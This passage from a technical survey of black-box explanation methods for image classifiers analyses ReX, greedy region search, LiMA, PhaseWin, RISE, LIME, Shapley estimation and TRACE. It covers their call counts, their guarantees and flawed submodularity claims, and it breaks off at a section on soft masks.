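The pseudocode divides a rectangle's responsibility evenly among its pixels. If the search above stopped after one cut, each top-right pixel would score 0.5/9,000, or about 0.000056, and each bottom-right pixel about 0.000037. Pixels in the smaller rectangle rank higher even though the two rectangles have equal responsibility. This makes some sense because a smaller rectangle locates the evidence more precisely. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler rule that gives every pixel the full responsibility of its rectangle, such as 1/5 when the smallest set that keeps the label has five parts. The two rules can produce different rankings from the same model calls.

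A single partition gives a crude ranking under either rule. All the pixels in a final rectangle have the same score, and two neighbouring pixels can have very different scores because a random cut fell between them. With many partitions, the rectangles overlap in different ways and the boundaries between scores become less sharp. Scores accumulate on the pixels that repeatedly appear in successful combinations.

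Chockler and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person in front of its middle. ResNet50 still labels the image "bus". After one starting partition, the map roughly marks the relevant areas. With more partitions, it develops two distinct peaks, one on each side of the person. By 100 partitions, the peak around the rear tyre dominates, but the other remains.

The noise from the random cuts falls with the square root of the number of partitions averaged, so going from 20 partitions to 80 halves it but takes about four times as many calls to the classifier. The average approaches the score that random rectangles give on average, not each pixel's exact responsibility, and any error common to all the partitions remains.

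### How many model calls it takes

Chockler and colleagues give the bound on model calls as

$$O(2^s \cdot n \cdot N),$$

where $s$ is the number of pieces per cut (four), $n$ is the number of pixels and $N$ is the number of starting partitions. The $O$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors.

The bound comes from multiplying the calls per cut by the cuts per run and by the $N$ runs. Testing every combination of the $s$ pieces from one cut takes at most $2^s$ calls. Each cut replaces one rectangle with $s$ smaller ones, adding $s-1$ rectangles. A run starts with one rectangle, the whole image, and ends with at most $n$, since no rectangle is smaller than a pixel. It therefore makes at most $(n-1)/(s-1)$ cuts, which is less than $n$. Restoring pixels in ranked order at the end adds at most $n$ calls.

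For a 224×224 image and 20 partitions, this comes to $16 \times 16{,}725 \times 20$, or about 5.4 million calls. If each piece must have at least 10 pixels, the number drops to about 535,000.

This count assumes that each rectangle is cut only once per run. That was true of the 2021 version, which refined every rectangle separately. ReX now refines combinations of rectangles, and each rectangle belongs to eight of the 16 combinations. If a user sets ReX to refine every combination that keeps the label, it may cut the same rectangle several times at each level, and the derivation no longer holds. By default, ReX avoids this by refining only one combination.

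Actual runs test far fewer images than the bound allows. In a tutorial in its documentation, ReX explains ResNet50's label for a photograph of a ladybird using ten starting partitions. It tested 1,106 masked images, and 343 kept the label. For the same settings, the bound's formula gives eight million, without any constant factor. The actual number is lower because most rectangles fail early and ReX never cuts them again.

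### What the result guarantees

The output is sufficient by construction, with one practical exception. According to ReX's *Configuration* page, a subset found while the classifier was processing 64 images at a time can sometimes fail when the classifier processes it alone. Rounding errors differ slightly between the two cases, which can change the label when it wins by a tiny margin. Running the final masked image once on its own or requiring a minimum confidence would catch this.

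Chockler and colleagues do not prove a limit on how much larger than the minimum the result can be. The hardness results described earlier rule out a useful limit that holds for all classifiers, but one could still exist for a narrower class of well-behaved classifiers. For now, the only evidence on this gap comes from examples, and one of them is discouraging. The ladybird tutorial ends with a subset of 0.28% of the image, or 140 pixels. The ReX home page reports a subset of 0.04%, or 20 pixels, for the same photograph, also with ResNet50. The runs may have differed in more than their random cuts, but if they used the same network weights and masking, the 140-pixel subset was at least seven times the minimum size.

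The output also need not be 1-minimal, because ReX adds pixels and never tries removing any. Suppose an image has two separate peaks, each containing a group of 100 pixels that is sufficient without the other, and the ranking alternates between them. ReX would add about 200 pixels before completing either group, and half of them would be unnecessary. By default, it also adds pixels in blocks of ten, so up to nine of the last ten may be unnecessary.

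The bus shows how this can mislead. From a ranking based on 30 partitions, Chockler and colleagues extract two explanations, one consisting of the front tyre and a very small piece of the rear tyre, the other of the rear tyre alone. They infer that the front tyre doesn't seem to be sufficient by itself, but this doesn't follow, because ReX would have included the piece of rear tyre whether or not it was needed, as long as it ranked high enough. Running the classifier once more with that piece also masked would show whether the front tyre is sufficient.

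The repeated trimming passes described in the previous section would make any ReX result 1-minimal. A pass takes 140 calls for the larger ladybird subset and about 2,000 for a subset covering 4% of an image, so there is hardly any reason to skip the trimming.

### When important pixels lie in unimportant rectangles

ReX relies on the assumption that the pixels with the highest responsibility lie in the rectangles with the highest responsibility. If this is false, discarding a rectangle at an early cut could discard those pixels.

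Chockler and colleagues argue that the assumption holds when important pixels have important neighbours, as they usually do in photographs because objects are continuous. They acknowledge that it can fail in principle but report never encountering such a case. But they couldn't have checked this directly on photographs, because finding the pixels with the highest responsibility is the intractable problem ReX was built to avoid.

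Rectangles can rank in the opposite order from the pixels inside them. Suppose the top-left rectangle keeps the label on its own, but only if at least 3,000 of its pixels are visible, while one pixel in the top right and one in the bottom right keep the label together but not separately. Among rectangles, the top-left one has a responsibility of 1 and the two on the right have 1/2 each. Among pixels, the two on the right have 1/2 each, while those in the top left have at most 1/3,000. If the top-left rectangle is smaller than the two right-hand rectangles combined, ReX continues with it and drops the other two.

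The assumption can also fail when the sufficiency test isn't monotone. A rectangle may contain a small sufficient subset but get a different label when shown whole, because its other pixels favour another class, as when the ladybug was classified as an "eft". A different random cut may separate the helpful pixels from the harmful ones, which is another reason to use many partitions.

Cutting the image into equal quarters splits an object in the exact centre across all four rectangles. If all four pieces are needed, each rectangle gets a responsibility of 1/4 and the cut provides no information. Random cuts mostly solve this problem. If the vertical and horizontal cuts fall at uniformly random positions, both miss an object spanning the middle fifth of the image in each direction 64% of the time. For an object spanning four fifths, that drops to 4%, but a classifier rarely needs to see all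 of such a large object.

Scattered evidence is harder for ReX to find. If the label depends on four small details, one near each corner, almost every random cut puts one detail in each rectangle. All four rectangles then have a responsibility of 1/4, and ReX stops at the first cut. New partitions don't help, and the final ranking depends more on where the cuts fell than on where the details are. ReX can also stop early when the evidence is plentiful. In a photograph filled with strawberries, each rectangle may be enough for the label on its own, so all four have a responsibility of 1. The paper's stopping rule then ends the search of that partition, even though any of the rectangles would have been a good place to continue.

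Someone can also create scattered evidence on purpose. An *adversarial* image has been altered slightly to make a classifier return the wrong label. If the alteration consists of scattered, isolated pixels, those pixels may determine the label while their neighbours contribute nothing. Continuity then doesn't help, and the search is likely to fail or return a very large explanation.

The error can be measured exactly in a much simpler setting. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, adapted ReX to true-or-false formulae small enough to compute responsibility exhaustively under the older definition. For random formulae with ten variables, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (zero for a perfect match) between the tool's scores and the exact ones averaged 0.072, lower than for any rival tool. But on non-monotone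 formulae, its accuracy in picking out the most responsible variables fell from 0.75 with three variables to 0.38 with ten. Variables in a formula don't have neighbours as pixels do, so the test is harder than a photograph would be, but it still suggests that the method loses much of its accuracy without continuity, even with very few variables.

### Settings a user can change

| Setting | Default | Effect of changing it |
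|---|---|---|
| Starting partitions | 20 | More give a smoother ranking and usually a smaller subset, and the calls grow in proportion |
| Combinations kept after each cut | 1, the smallest in area | More let the search follow several leads, but can slow it greatly |
| Position of the cuts | uniformly random | A distribution favouring the middle gives more equal rectangles |
| Minimum rectangle size | 10 pixels | A smaller value locates evidence more finely, and a larger one saves calls |
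| Maximum depth | about 10 successive cuts | A lower value leaves coarser rectangles |
| Confidence filter | off | Drops combinations that keep the label with too little confidence |
| Pixels restored per step | 10 | Fewer can trim the end of the subset, and more save calls |

The number of partitions is the safest setting to increase. The tutorial recommends increasing it when an explanation looks strange, especially if ReX has tested few masked images or made few successive cuts. The documentation recommends only uniform cuts and calls the alternatives experimental.

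Averaging over more partitions can partly make up for a larger minimum rectangle size, and vice versa. The 2021 version stopped splitting a rectangle when its height or width was less than a tenth of the image's, which on a 224×224 image leaves pieces of up to several hundred pixels. But it averaged over 50 partitions, and where rectangles from different partitions overlap, the average can show details smaller than any single rectangle.

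Pruning, the choice of how many combinations to keep, has the least predictable effect. Kelly and colleagues adapted ReX to object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. To save calls, their version stops testing at each level once one combination works and discards the rest. They acknowledge that the resulting explanation depends on the order of the tests and may not be the smallest. In one example, the explanation for "person" was the person's foot. They write that the original ReX doesn't have this problem because it computes the responsibility of every part before discarding any.

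ReX's current default is a milder form of the same shortcut. It tests all the combinations at a cut, then continues with only the smallest one that works. This removes the dependence on test order, but the smallest combination of rectangles doesn't always contain the smallest set of pixels, as the example with 3,000 pixels shows. Other random partitions may recover some of what one run discarded. A user can also keep a few combinations instead of one and limit the number tested per partition, which is unlimited by default.

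The default rule prefers the smallest combination, which makes very weak evidence more likely. The confidence filter guards against this. If the filter is set to 0.5, ReX pursues only combinations that keep at least half of the original confidence. The filter applies only while ReX builds the ranking, so the final subset can still have very low confidence unless the user also sets a minimum for the extraction step.

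## Adding image regions one at a time

Forward greedy search works in the opposite direction to backward selection. It starts from a blank image, which the user has usually cut into 50 or 100 superpixels, and builds up a subset:

1. Score each hidden region by showing it together with the regions already chosen.
2. Permanently add the region with the highest score.
3. Repeat until the label returns, or until every region has a place in the ranking.

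As in backward selection, each round has one fewer region to score, so a full ranking takes $n(n+1)/2$ scorings, or about $n^2/2$. Ranking 50 regions takes 1,275 scorings, and ranking 100 takes 5,050. Ranking single pixels would again take more than a billion, so forward search normally works with regions.

A search that stops after $k$ picks needs only $kn - k(k-1)/2$ scorings. Restoring the label with five of 50 regions therefore takes 240, compared with up to 2.4 million for exhaustive search. The final subset is sufficient but may not be 1-minimal, because a region that helped early on may be unnecessary once others are visible.

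### Scoring a region by showing it and by hiding it

The simplest score is $G(X)$, the classifier's confidence in the original class when only the regions in $X$ are visible. Several recent methods also measure the confidence when exactly those regions are hidden. If $U$ is the set of all regions, the two-sided score is

$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X).$$

The first term is high if showing the regions restores the prediction, and the difference between the other two is high if hiding the regions destroys the prediction. Scoring a set of regions now takes two model calls, so a full ranking of 100 regions takes 10,100 calls.

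Hiding regions can reveal evidence that raises the classifier's confidence only in combination. Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle, with each wheel in its own region and a patch of road in a third. The classifier's confidence in "bicycle" is 0.8 with both wheels visible and 0 with one or none, and the road always adds 0.1. A search that uses $G$ alone starts with the road, because a single wheel scores 0. The two-sided search starts with a wheel, because hiding either wheel lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.1. Each wheel therefore scores $0 + 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, while the road scores $0.1 + 0.9 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

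### Filling the ranking from both ends

In *Less is More*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined greedy search with a score that includes this pair of measurements. They formed the regions from an existing saliency map. For bird photographs, they cut the image into 100 patches, sorted these by importance on the map, and put them into groups of four. A region could therefore consist of scattered patches, and the result depended on the map.

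Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) removed this dependence in *Less is More*, a successor with the same main title. LiMA, their method, uses superpixels or regions outlined by Segment Anything and fills the ranking from both ends. After each pick for the top, it takes the few regions with the smallest gains as candidates for the bottom. It then adds the candidate that gives the lowest score when combined with the regions already at the bottom.

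Each round of LiMA removes two regions from the pool instead of one. With 49 regions and eight candidates for each bottom place, LiMA takes 805 scorings, compared with 1,225 for plain greedy search. The number still grows with the square of $n$, at about $n^2/4$. LiMA doesn't reduce the number of scorings when the label returns early. By the fifth pick, it has used 257 and plain greedy search 235, because LiMA has also ranked regions that the subset doesn't need.

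### PhaseWin

Plain greedy search rescores every remaining region after each pick, although most of the low-scoring ones will stay low. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, reduce this work by dividing the search into phases, each of which begins with one full scan:

1. Score all remaining regions and add the best one, called the anchor. Its gain becomes the reference for the phase.
2. Compare the other gains with two thresholds, each a fixed fraction of the reference. Regions above the upper threshold enter a pool for this phase, those between the thresholds wait for the next phase, and PhaseWin discards the rest.
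3. Sort the pool by the gains from the scan and put the top regions in a window, which holds 16 regions when the image has 50.
4. Rescore only the most promising regions in the window. Add or postpone those that still do well, and refill the window from the pool.
5. End the phase early if a rescored gain falls below a set fraction of the reference.

Suppose the first scan of a dog photograph gives gains of 0.40 for an ear, 0.34 for an eye, 0.30 for the muzzle, 0.10 for the collar and 0.002 for the sky. The ear is the anchor. With thresholds at 70% and 1% of its gain, PhaseWin puts the eye and the muzzle in the pool, defers the collar and discards the sky. With the ear visible, the eye adds 0.25. If the exit fraction is one half, this is enough for PhaseWin to accept the eye, and the reference becomes 0.25. The muzzle now adds only 0.05, so the phase ends after seven scorings and two picks.

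PhaseWin's printed pseudocode never returns regions like the muzzle to the waiting list, so a reimplementation that follows it would leave them out of the ranking. The experiments also use a different exit rule, based on how the ratio between successive scores changes.

The number of scorings PhaseWin saves depends on how many regions it adds per phase. With 50 regions and five added per phase, the scans take 275 scorings and the windows at least 40 more, compared with 1,275 for plain greedy search. But if PhaseWin still adds five per phase as the number of regions $n$ increases, the number of scorings again grows with the square of $n$. It grows linearly only if the number of phases stays roughly constant.

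### The 63% guarantee

Papers on greedy region search often cite a theorem that Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978. After $k$ picks, greedy search has at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best score that any $k$ regions could reach:

$$F(S_k) \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) \max_{|X| \le k} F(X).$$

The theorem requires a score that is never negative, never falls when a region is added, and is submodular, meaning that a region adds at least as much to a set as to any larger set containing it.

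The proof bounds the gap between the best score and the current one. Adding all $k$ regions of the best set to the current set would close this gap. Under submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of these regions closes at least $1/k$ of the gap. The greedy pick closes at least as much. After $k$ picks, the remaining gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original, which is less than $1/e$, or about 37%.

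Even when the theorem applies, it limits the loss in score, not the size of the subset. Regions with 63% of the best score may fail to restore the label. As an earlier section explained, no fast method can guarantee a subset of nearly minimum size for every network.

Gu and colleagues prove that the theorem can't apply to the two-sided score except in a trivial case. Adding the score of a set to that of its complement gives

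$$F(X) + F(U \setminus X) = 2G(U),$$

because the terms $G(X)$ and $G(U \setminus X)$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. Suppose that $F$ is submodular, which is equivalent to

$$F(A) + F(B) \ge F(A \cup B) + F(A \cap B)$$

for all sets $A$ and $B$. Apply this to the complements of $A$ and $B$, and replace the score of each complement by $2G(U)$ minus the score of the original set. The constants cancel and the inequality reverses:

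$$F(A) + F(B) \le F(A \cup B) + F(A \cap B).$$

Both inequalities hold only if the two sides are equal, which means each region adds a fixed amount regardless of what else is visible. Scoring each region once and sorting the scores would then give the exact optimum without greedy search.

### Which published scores the refutation covers

The 2024 score has four equally weighted terms. Two are the two-sided pair, where $G$ is similarity to the target class's features. The third measures how certain a separately trained network is about the visible regions. The fourth, called effectiveness, rewards variety by summing each chosen region's distance to the most similar other chosen region.

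The refutation undermines the published proof, which treats the four terms one by one, but their sum could still be submodular, because a sum can be submodular even if one part of it isn't. For the pair, Chen and colleagues assume that each region is so small that the network's response changes linearly, and conclude that adding a region to a small set and to a large set gives approximately equal gains. But a linear response covers only the additive case, which is trivially submodular, and in their bird experiments each region covered 4% of the image, which is hardly small enough to ignore interactions between regions.

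The effectiveness term breaks both of the theorem's main conditions. Two regions with unrelated features are at a distance of 1 from each other, so their effectiveness is 2. Adding an exact copy of the first region lowers the effectiveness to 1, because the distance between that region and its copy is 0. Adding a region halfway between the original two instead lowers it from 2 to 0.88. But if copies of both originals are already present, adding the same halfway region raises it from 0 to 0.29. The halfway region therefore adds more to the larger set, which violates submodularity.

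LiMA weights the showing term at 20 and the hiding term at 5, so its scores for a set and its complement no longer have a constant sum. A similar argument still works for this weighted pair. Let $\Gamma(S)$ be the extra amount that two regions add to $G$ together, beyond their separate gains, when the regions in $S$ are visible. Let $T$ be all the regions outside $S$ and the two in question. If the weighted pair is submodular, then

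$$20\,\Gamma(S) \le 5\,\Gamma(T) \quad \text{and} \quad 20\,\Gamma(T) \le 5\,\Gamma(S).$$

Combining these gives $20\,\Gamma(S) \le 1.25\,\Gamma(S)$, which holds only if $\Gamma(S)$ is zero or negative. The weighted pair can therefore be submodular only if no two regions are worth more together than separately. The bicycle wheels are a counterexample. The LiMA paper nevertheless stated a bound of $1 - 1/e - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ allows for good regions that the search has already ranked at the bottom.

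In December 2025, Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan still used the guarantee in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, citing the theorem and stating that their two scores are monotone and submodular. Both scores contain a showing term, a hiding term and a new term for the network's uncertainty. They estimate this uncertainty by adding random noise to the network's weights, then rescale the results to run from 0 to 1 within each batch of images. A subset's score therefore depends on the noise and on the other images in the batch, but the theorem requires each subset to have a fixed score.

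*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shares authors with LiMA and uses a similar score, but it drops the assumption of strict submodularity and doesn't rely on a formal guarantee. Gu and colleagues also replaced the submodular account they gave in an earlier conference paper.

### When two regions matter only together

Greedy search can fail badly when the image contains a second bicycle, with its wheels in regions C and D. The confidence is now 0.8 if at least one bicycle has both wheels visible, and the road in region E again adds 0.1.

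| First region | Confidence with only it visible | Confidence with only it hidden | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or D | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Hiding one wheel no longer lowers the confidence, because the other bicycle is still complete. The search therefore starts with the road. All four wheels then have a gain of 0, so the second pick is arbitrary. If it is A, the two chosen regions score 0.2. The two wheels of one bicycle would score 0.8, so greedy search reaches a quarter of the best score instead of the guaranteed 63%. If the road added only 0.01 to the confidence, greedy search would reach 2.5%. Showing more regions never lowers the score in this example, so the failure comes entirely from how the wheels interact.

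At the third pick, adding either B or C raises the score to 1.0. B completes the first bicycle and restores the label, while C only leaves the second bicycle incomplete among the hidden regions. If the search picks C, it needs a fourth region to restore the label, so it ends with four of the five regions when two would be enough. The hiding term that helped with one bicycle can therefore lead the search away from a small sufficient subset.

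LiMA may do worse on this image, because after picking the road it must rank one of the four apparently worthless wheels last. Backward selection does better because once it removes one wheel, the other wheel of that bicycle is useless and is removed next, followed by the road. This leaves the two wheels of the other bicycle. Trimming the four-region result also leaves two wheels and takes four model calls.

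Real classifiers show abrupt jumps. Chen and colleagues ran LiMA on 1,000 correctly classified images for each of three models and counted how often adding one region changed the model's response by more than 0.5. This happened more often in large models trained on web data than in models trained on ImageNet. In one large model, sharp drops of this size were more common on misclassified images. These results make it risky to assume that gains always shrink as the subset grows, but they don't measure interactions directly, because a jump can come from one decisive region as well as from a combination of regions.

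### What PhaseWin assumes instead

Gu and colleagues replace submodularity with a model of how evidence accumulates. They assume that the score never falls when a region is added, and that the regions form $q$ blocks, such as one for a dog's head and another for its body. The first region from a block brings most of that block's gain, and further regions from it add little:

$$F(X) = \Phi(B(X)) + R(X).$$

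Here $B(X)$ is the set of blocks with at least one region in $X$, and $\Phi$ is a monotone submodular score for blocks. $R$ covers everything else. Adding a region raises $R$ by at most $\varepsilon_R$, which must be smaller than the least that a new block can add.

Redundancy of this kind is plausible for neighbouring patches of fur. But the assumption contradicts the two-sided score that PhaseWin uses. Because $F(X)$ and $F(U \setminus X)$ have a constant sum, a region $a$ must have the same gain whether the search adds it first or last:

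$$F(\{a\}) - F(\varnothing) = F(U) - F(U \setminus \{a\}).$$

Suppose $a$ shares a block with another region. If the search adds $a$ first, $a$ opens the block and its gain is large. If the search adds $a$ last, the block is already open and the gain from $a$ is at most $\varepsilon_R$. The two gains can't be equal, so the assumption holds only if every region is its own block.

That removes the theoretical argument for linear scaling. The theorem limits the number of scorings to about $(q+1)\,n$ times a factor that depends on the window. If every region is its own block, then $q = n$ and the limit is quadratic again. PhaseWin's model calls still grew almost linearly in one object-detection test, where doubling the regions from 50 to 100 multiplied them by 2.2 and multiplied greedy search's calls by four.

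A one-sided score would avoid the contradiction, although neural networks may still not fit the model. Extra pixels can change the predicted label from "ladybug" to "eft", so confidence sometimes falls as more of the image appears. Gu and colleagues also show that in a greedy search on Florence-2, a model that handles images and text, the gains grew as the search added regions. They interpret this as regions reinforcing one another. The block model predicts the opposite, and PhaseWin saves relatively few calls on Florence-2.

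The second assumption is that each unopened block still has at least one region that PhaseWin hasn't discarded. Gu and colleagues argue that this normally holds because they set the lower threshold so low that PhaseWin rarely discards anything. However, a region with a gain of zero or less falls below any positive threshold. In the two-bicycle image, the road becomes the anchor and all four wheels have a gain of 0, so PhaseWin as printed discards the wheels and returns only the road.

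The third assumption links the two-sided score to the classifier's confidence. For every subset, $F(X)$ must lie between two linear functions of $G(X)$, whose slopes and intercepts are the same for all subsets. Some link is necessary because the search maximizes $F$, while users care about $G$. But any classifier satisfies this condition if the constants are loose enough, and the resulting guarantee is then trivial. Gu and colleagues expect a slope of at most 1 for the lower function and at least 1 for the upper one, but do not specify the values.

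Under these assumptions, PhaseWin's guarantee approaches 63% only if each pick is nearly the best available and discarding has a negligible effect. If we know only that each pick achieves at least half the best available gain, the guarantee after ten picks is 40%, minus an allowance for $R$.

PhaseWin's most obvious failures occur when early gains predict later ones poorly. In 13% of 27,000 classification tests, plain greedy search beat it by more than ten points of insertion AUC on a 100-point scale. Gu and colleagues attribute this to segments so small that they split the evidence into unstable fragments. Coarser segments closed most of the gap in the three worst cases, but we can't tell how often this remedy works from three cases chosen for their large gaps. They also report that the average gap is small once they exclude the 13%, as expected, because those are the tests where PhaseWin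 did worst against greedy search.

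## Sampling random masks, optimising masks and training models to select pixels

Greedy search can miss the two wheels of a bicycle because it scores each region by what that region adds to the current subset. Other methods test whole masks drawn at random, adjust every pixel of a mask at once, or train a network to choose the pixels, rather than build a subset step by step.

### Averaging over random masks

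RISE, as described earlier, averages the classifier's confidence over the random masks $M$ that show a given pixel:

$$S(i) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[f(x_M) \mid i \in M\right].$$

RISE estimates this average from a few thousand masks. To make each mask, Petsiuk and colleagues draw a coarse grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarge it smoothly to image size and shift it by a random number of pixels. They don't switch each pixel on or off independently, because small changes to such speckled masks can change the confidence sharply and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. Enlarging the grid smoothly leaves some pixels partly dimmed, so RISE's score equals the average above only if we ignore that step, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

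LIME also masks random combinations, but of superpixels, and then fits a linear formula to the results. It chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_M \pi_M \Big( f(x_M) - w_0 - \sum_{i \in M} w_i \Big)^2,$$

where $\pi_M$ is larger for masks that hide less of the image. The weight $w_i$ becomes the score of superpixel $i$.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the $n$ units and the payoff is the classifier's score. A unit's value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every set of other units that could already be visible:

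$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\right].$$

The values add up to the difference between the score of the full image and that of the blank one.

The four-region toy image has 16 masks, so all three scores can be computed exactly from them. The LIME scores in the table weight every mask equally.

| Region | RISE | LIME | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
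| A | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

RISE and LIME give A and D the same score, although A alone keeps the label and D alone doesn't. If D is ranked first, restoring regions in ranked order gives AD, which is twice the size of the minimum. The Shapley value separates A from D because it gives every subset size the same total weight, so the case where A is shown alone gets a quarter of the weight.

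This table has no sampling error. The tie arises because each method summarises 16 results with one number per region. LIME's formula, for example, predicts 0.625 for both AB and BD, but AB fails and BD passes. *A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification* attributes LIME's problems with fidelity and stability to its random masks and its superpixels. The linear formula also causes errors that drawing more masks doesn't remove.

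### How the error falls with the number of masks

If each pixel is visible with probability $p$, about $Np$ of $N$ masks contribute to its RISE score. The standard error is therefore roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Np}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the classifier's confidence from mask to mask. With $\sigma = 0.3$, $p = 0.5$ and 5,000 masks, it is 0.006. As with ReX's partitions, halving it takes four times as many masks.

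An error of 0.006 matters little in a heat map but can change how pixels are ranked. If the true scores of two distant pixels differ by 0.006, the error in that difference is also about 0.006, because the masks that show both pixels cancel out. RISE then puts them in the wrong order about 16% of the time, or 37% if the scores differ by only 0.002. For a difference of 0.001, reducing the error to half the difference, 0.0005, would take about 720,000 masks, or 12 minutes at 1,000 model calls a second. With 50,176 pixels, many scores differ by much less than 0.001. Neighbouring pixels usually share a grid cell and therefore most of their error, so the noise appears as smooth blobs that are easy to mistake for evidence.

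Part of this error is avoidable. Petsiuk and colleagues' published formula divides by the expected number of masks showing the pixel, $Np$, instead of the actual number. A pixel visible in more masks than expected therefore gets a higher score for that reason alone. If the average confidence is 0.5, this doubles the error in the difference between two pixels' scores to about 0.012. Dividing by the actual count avoids the problem without extra model calls.

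When scores are close, noise can make the subset larger than necessary. In the two-bicycle image, all four wheels have the same true score, so noise determines their order. The top two wheels belong to the same bicycle only a third of the time. Otherwise, the subset must include a third wheel to restore the label.

Random masks can find evidence that counts only in combination, if enough masks show all of it. Suppose the label returns whenever ten particular regions out of 50 are visible. At $p = 0.5$, about five of 5,000 masks show all ten. Each of the other 40 regions has a 1-in-32 chance of being visible in all five, so one or two of them will look as important as the ten. Trimming can then remove them. If 20 regions must be visible, only one mask in a million shows them all, and the map will almost certainly be blank. Raising $p$ to 0.9 would help, since 12% of the masks would then show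 all 20.

### Estimating Shapley values with fewer calls

Computing a region's exact Shapley value requires the score of every subset of regions, so with 50 regions it is as intractable as exhaustive search. A simple way to estimate it is to reveal the regions in random order, record how much each adds to the score, and average over many orders. One order takes about 50 model calls, so 100 orders take 5,000. If a region's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of its average over 100 orders is 0.01. But when the score is a probability, the 50 values add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.02, only twice the error. With 50,000 single pixels instead of regions, the average would be at most 0.00002.

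KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a regression instead. It fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME, but forces it to be exact for the blank and the full image, and gives a mask with $s$ of $n$ units visible the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

If the fit includes every mask, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP fits a sample of masks, so its coefficients are estimates with sampling error. With 50 regions, the formula gives masks that show only one region or hide only one, taken together, more than 25 times the total weight of masks that show exactly half. Sampling therefore concentrates on nearly blank and nearly complete images.

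Some images have a structure that makes sampling unnecessary. The h-Shap method of Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), which *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* tests on brain scans, cuts the image into quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values from 16 masked images. It then repeats this only within quadrants whose value is high enough. The resulting values are exact if the classifier responds whenever at least one relevant patch is visible. This is plausible for a haemorrhage detector, but not for a classifier that recognises a bicycle only when both wheels are visible.

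Shapley values, even exact ones, divide credit among units but don't identify which units are sufficient. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* connects the two by treating a subset and the rest of the image as the only two players. It proves that a subset with small errors in sufficiency and necessity must have a large Shapley value when the two errors have equal weight. The theorem is stated for any weighting, but the proof doesn't work for unequal weights. For example, in an image of two bicycles and nothing else, each bicycle is sufficient. With all the weight on sufficiency, the theorem would imply that each gets the full credit, but each gets only half.

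### Letting earlier masks guide later ones

RISE draws each mask without regard to the results so far. In 2026, *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* introduced an explainer based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample by a guided random walk. With default settings, it works on an 8×8 grid for 4,000 steps:

1. Change the current mask slightly to get a proposal.
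2. Measure the distance $d$ between the classifier's confidence on the proposal and on the full image.
3. Reject the proposal if $d$ is 0.1 or more. Otherwise, move to it with a probability that depends on how its distance compares with that of the current mask.
4. At the end, add up the accepted masks, each weighted by its confidence.

The probability in step 3 is $e^{-d_{\text{new}}}/e^{-d_{\text{old}}}$, capped at 1, with a correction for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. Once the walk has reached a valid mask, both distances are below 0.1, so the probability without the correction is at least 90%. The cut-off and the way the method generates proposals therefore guide the walk almost entirely.

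Standard Metropolis–Hastings guarantees that the averages converge to the right values if the walk runs long enough and can reach every mask. This guarantee doesn't hold for the explainer, for two reasons. First, its cut-off can separate groups of valid masks, so a walk that starts around one bicycle may never reach the other. Second, the published pseudocode counts each accepted mask only once, whereas the standard algorithm counts the current mask again whenever it rejects a proposal. The pseudocode's burn-in period should also discard the early part of the walk, but it skips the sampling too, so the walk still starts from a random mask.

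Maps made by aiming for the original confidence, rather than the highest, include regions that count against the label, much as the 1-complete subsets described earlier add pixels until the confidence matches exactly. RISE usually does better on the insertion and deletion metrics, which reward only supporting evidence. A variant called MHE-e replaces the distance with the confidence and comes closer to RISE.

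The walk is also slow because each step depends on the one before. It took 62 seconds per image on a V100 GPU. RISE took 51 seconds when it tested one mask at a time, but only four seconds in batches of 100.

If the goal is to find a subset, the individual masks are worth keeping as well as the average. A mask that kept the label has already passed the test, apart from its partly dimmed pixels, whereas the brightest part of the averaged map has not been tested. TRACE, the method in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), samples masks with exactly $k$ visible regions and keeps the best one it has seen. After each round, it makes the regions that appear most often among the best masks more likely to be drawn again. The number of model calls is the number of rounds times the number of masks per round, regardless of how many regions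 there are.

On the two-bicycle image with $k = 2$, two of the ten possible pairs form a complete bicycle. Ten random draws therefore find one 89% of the time, while greedy search starts with the road. TRACE's learning step helps less. If both bicycles appear equally often among the best masks, it learns to choose wheels over the road, but not which wheels belong together, because it stores one number per region. The share of successful draws rises from a fifth to a third and stays there until one bicycle happens to appear more often among the best masks.

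TRACE does not guarantee that its mask is the best of its size, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The user also has to choose $k$, and the best mask found with $k$ regions may not keep the label, so finding a small sufficient subset means trying several values. If a particular set of ten regions out of 50 keeps the label and no other combination raises the confidence, the best masks of a round are no better than the others and give no information about which regions to keep.

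### Soft masks

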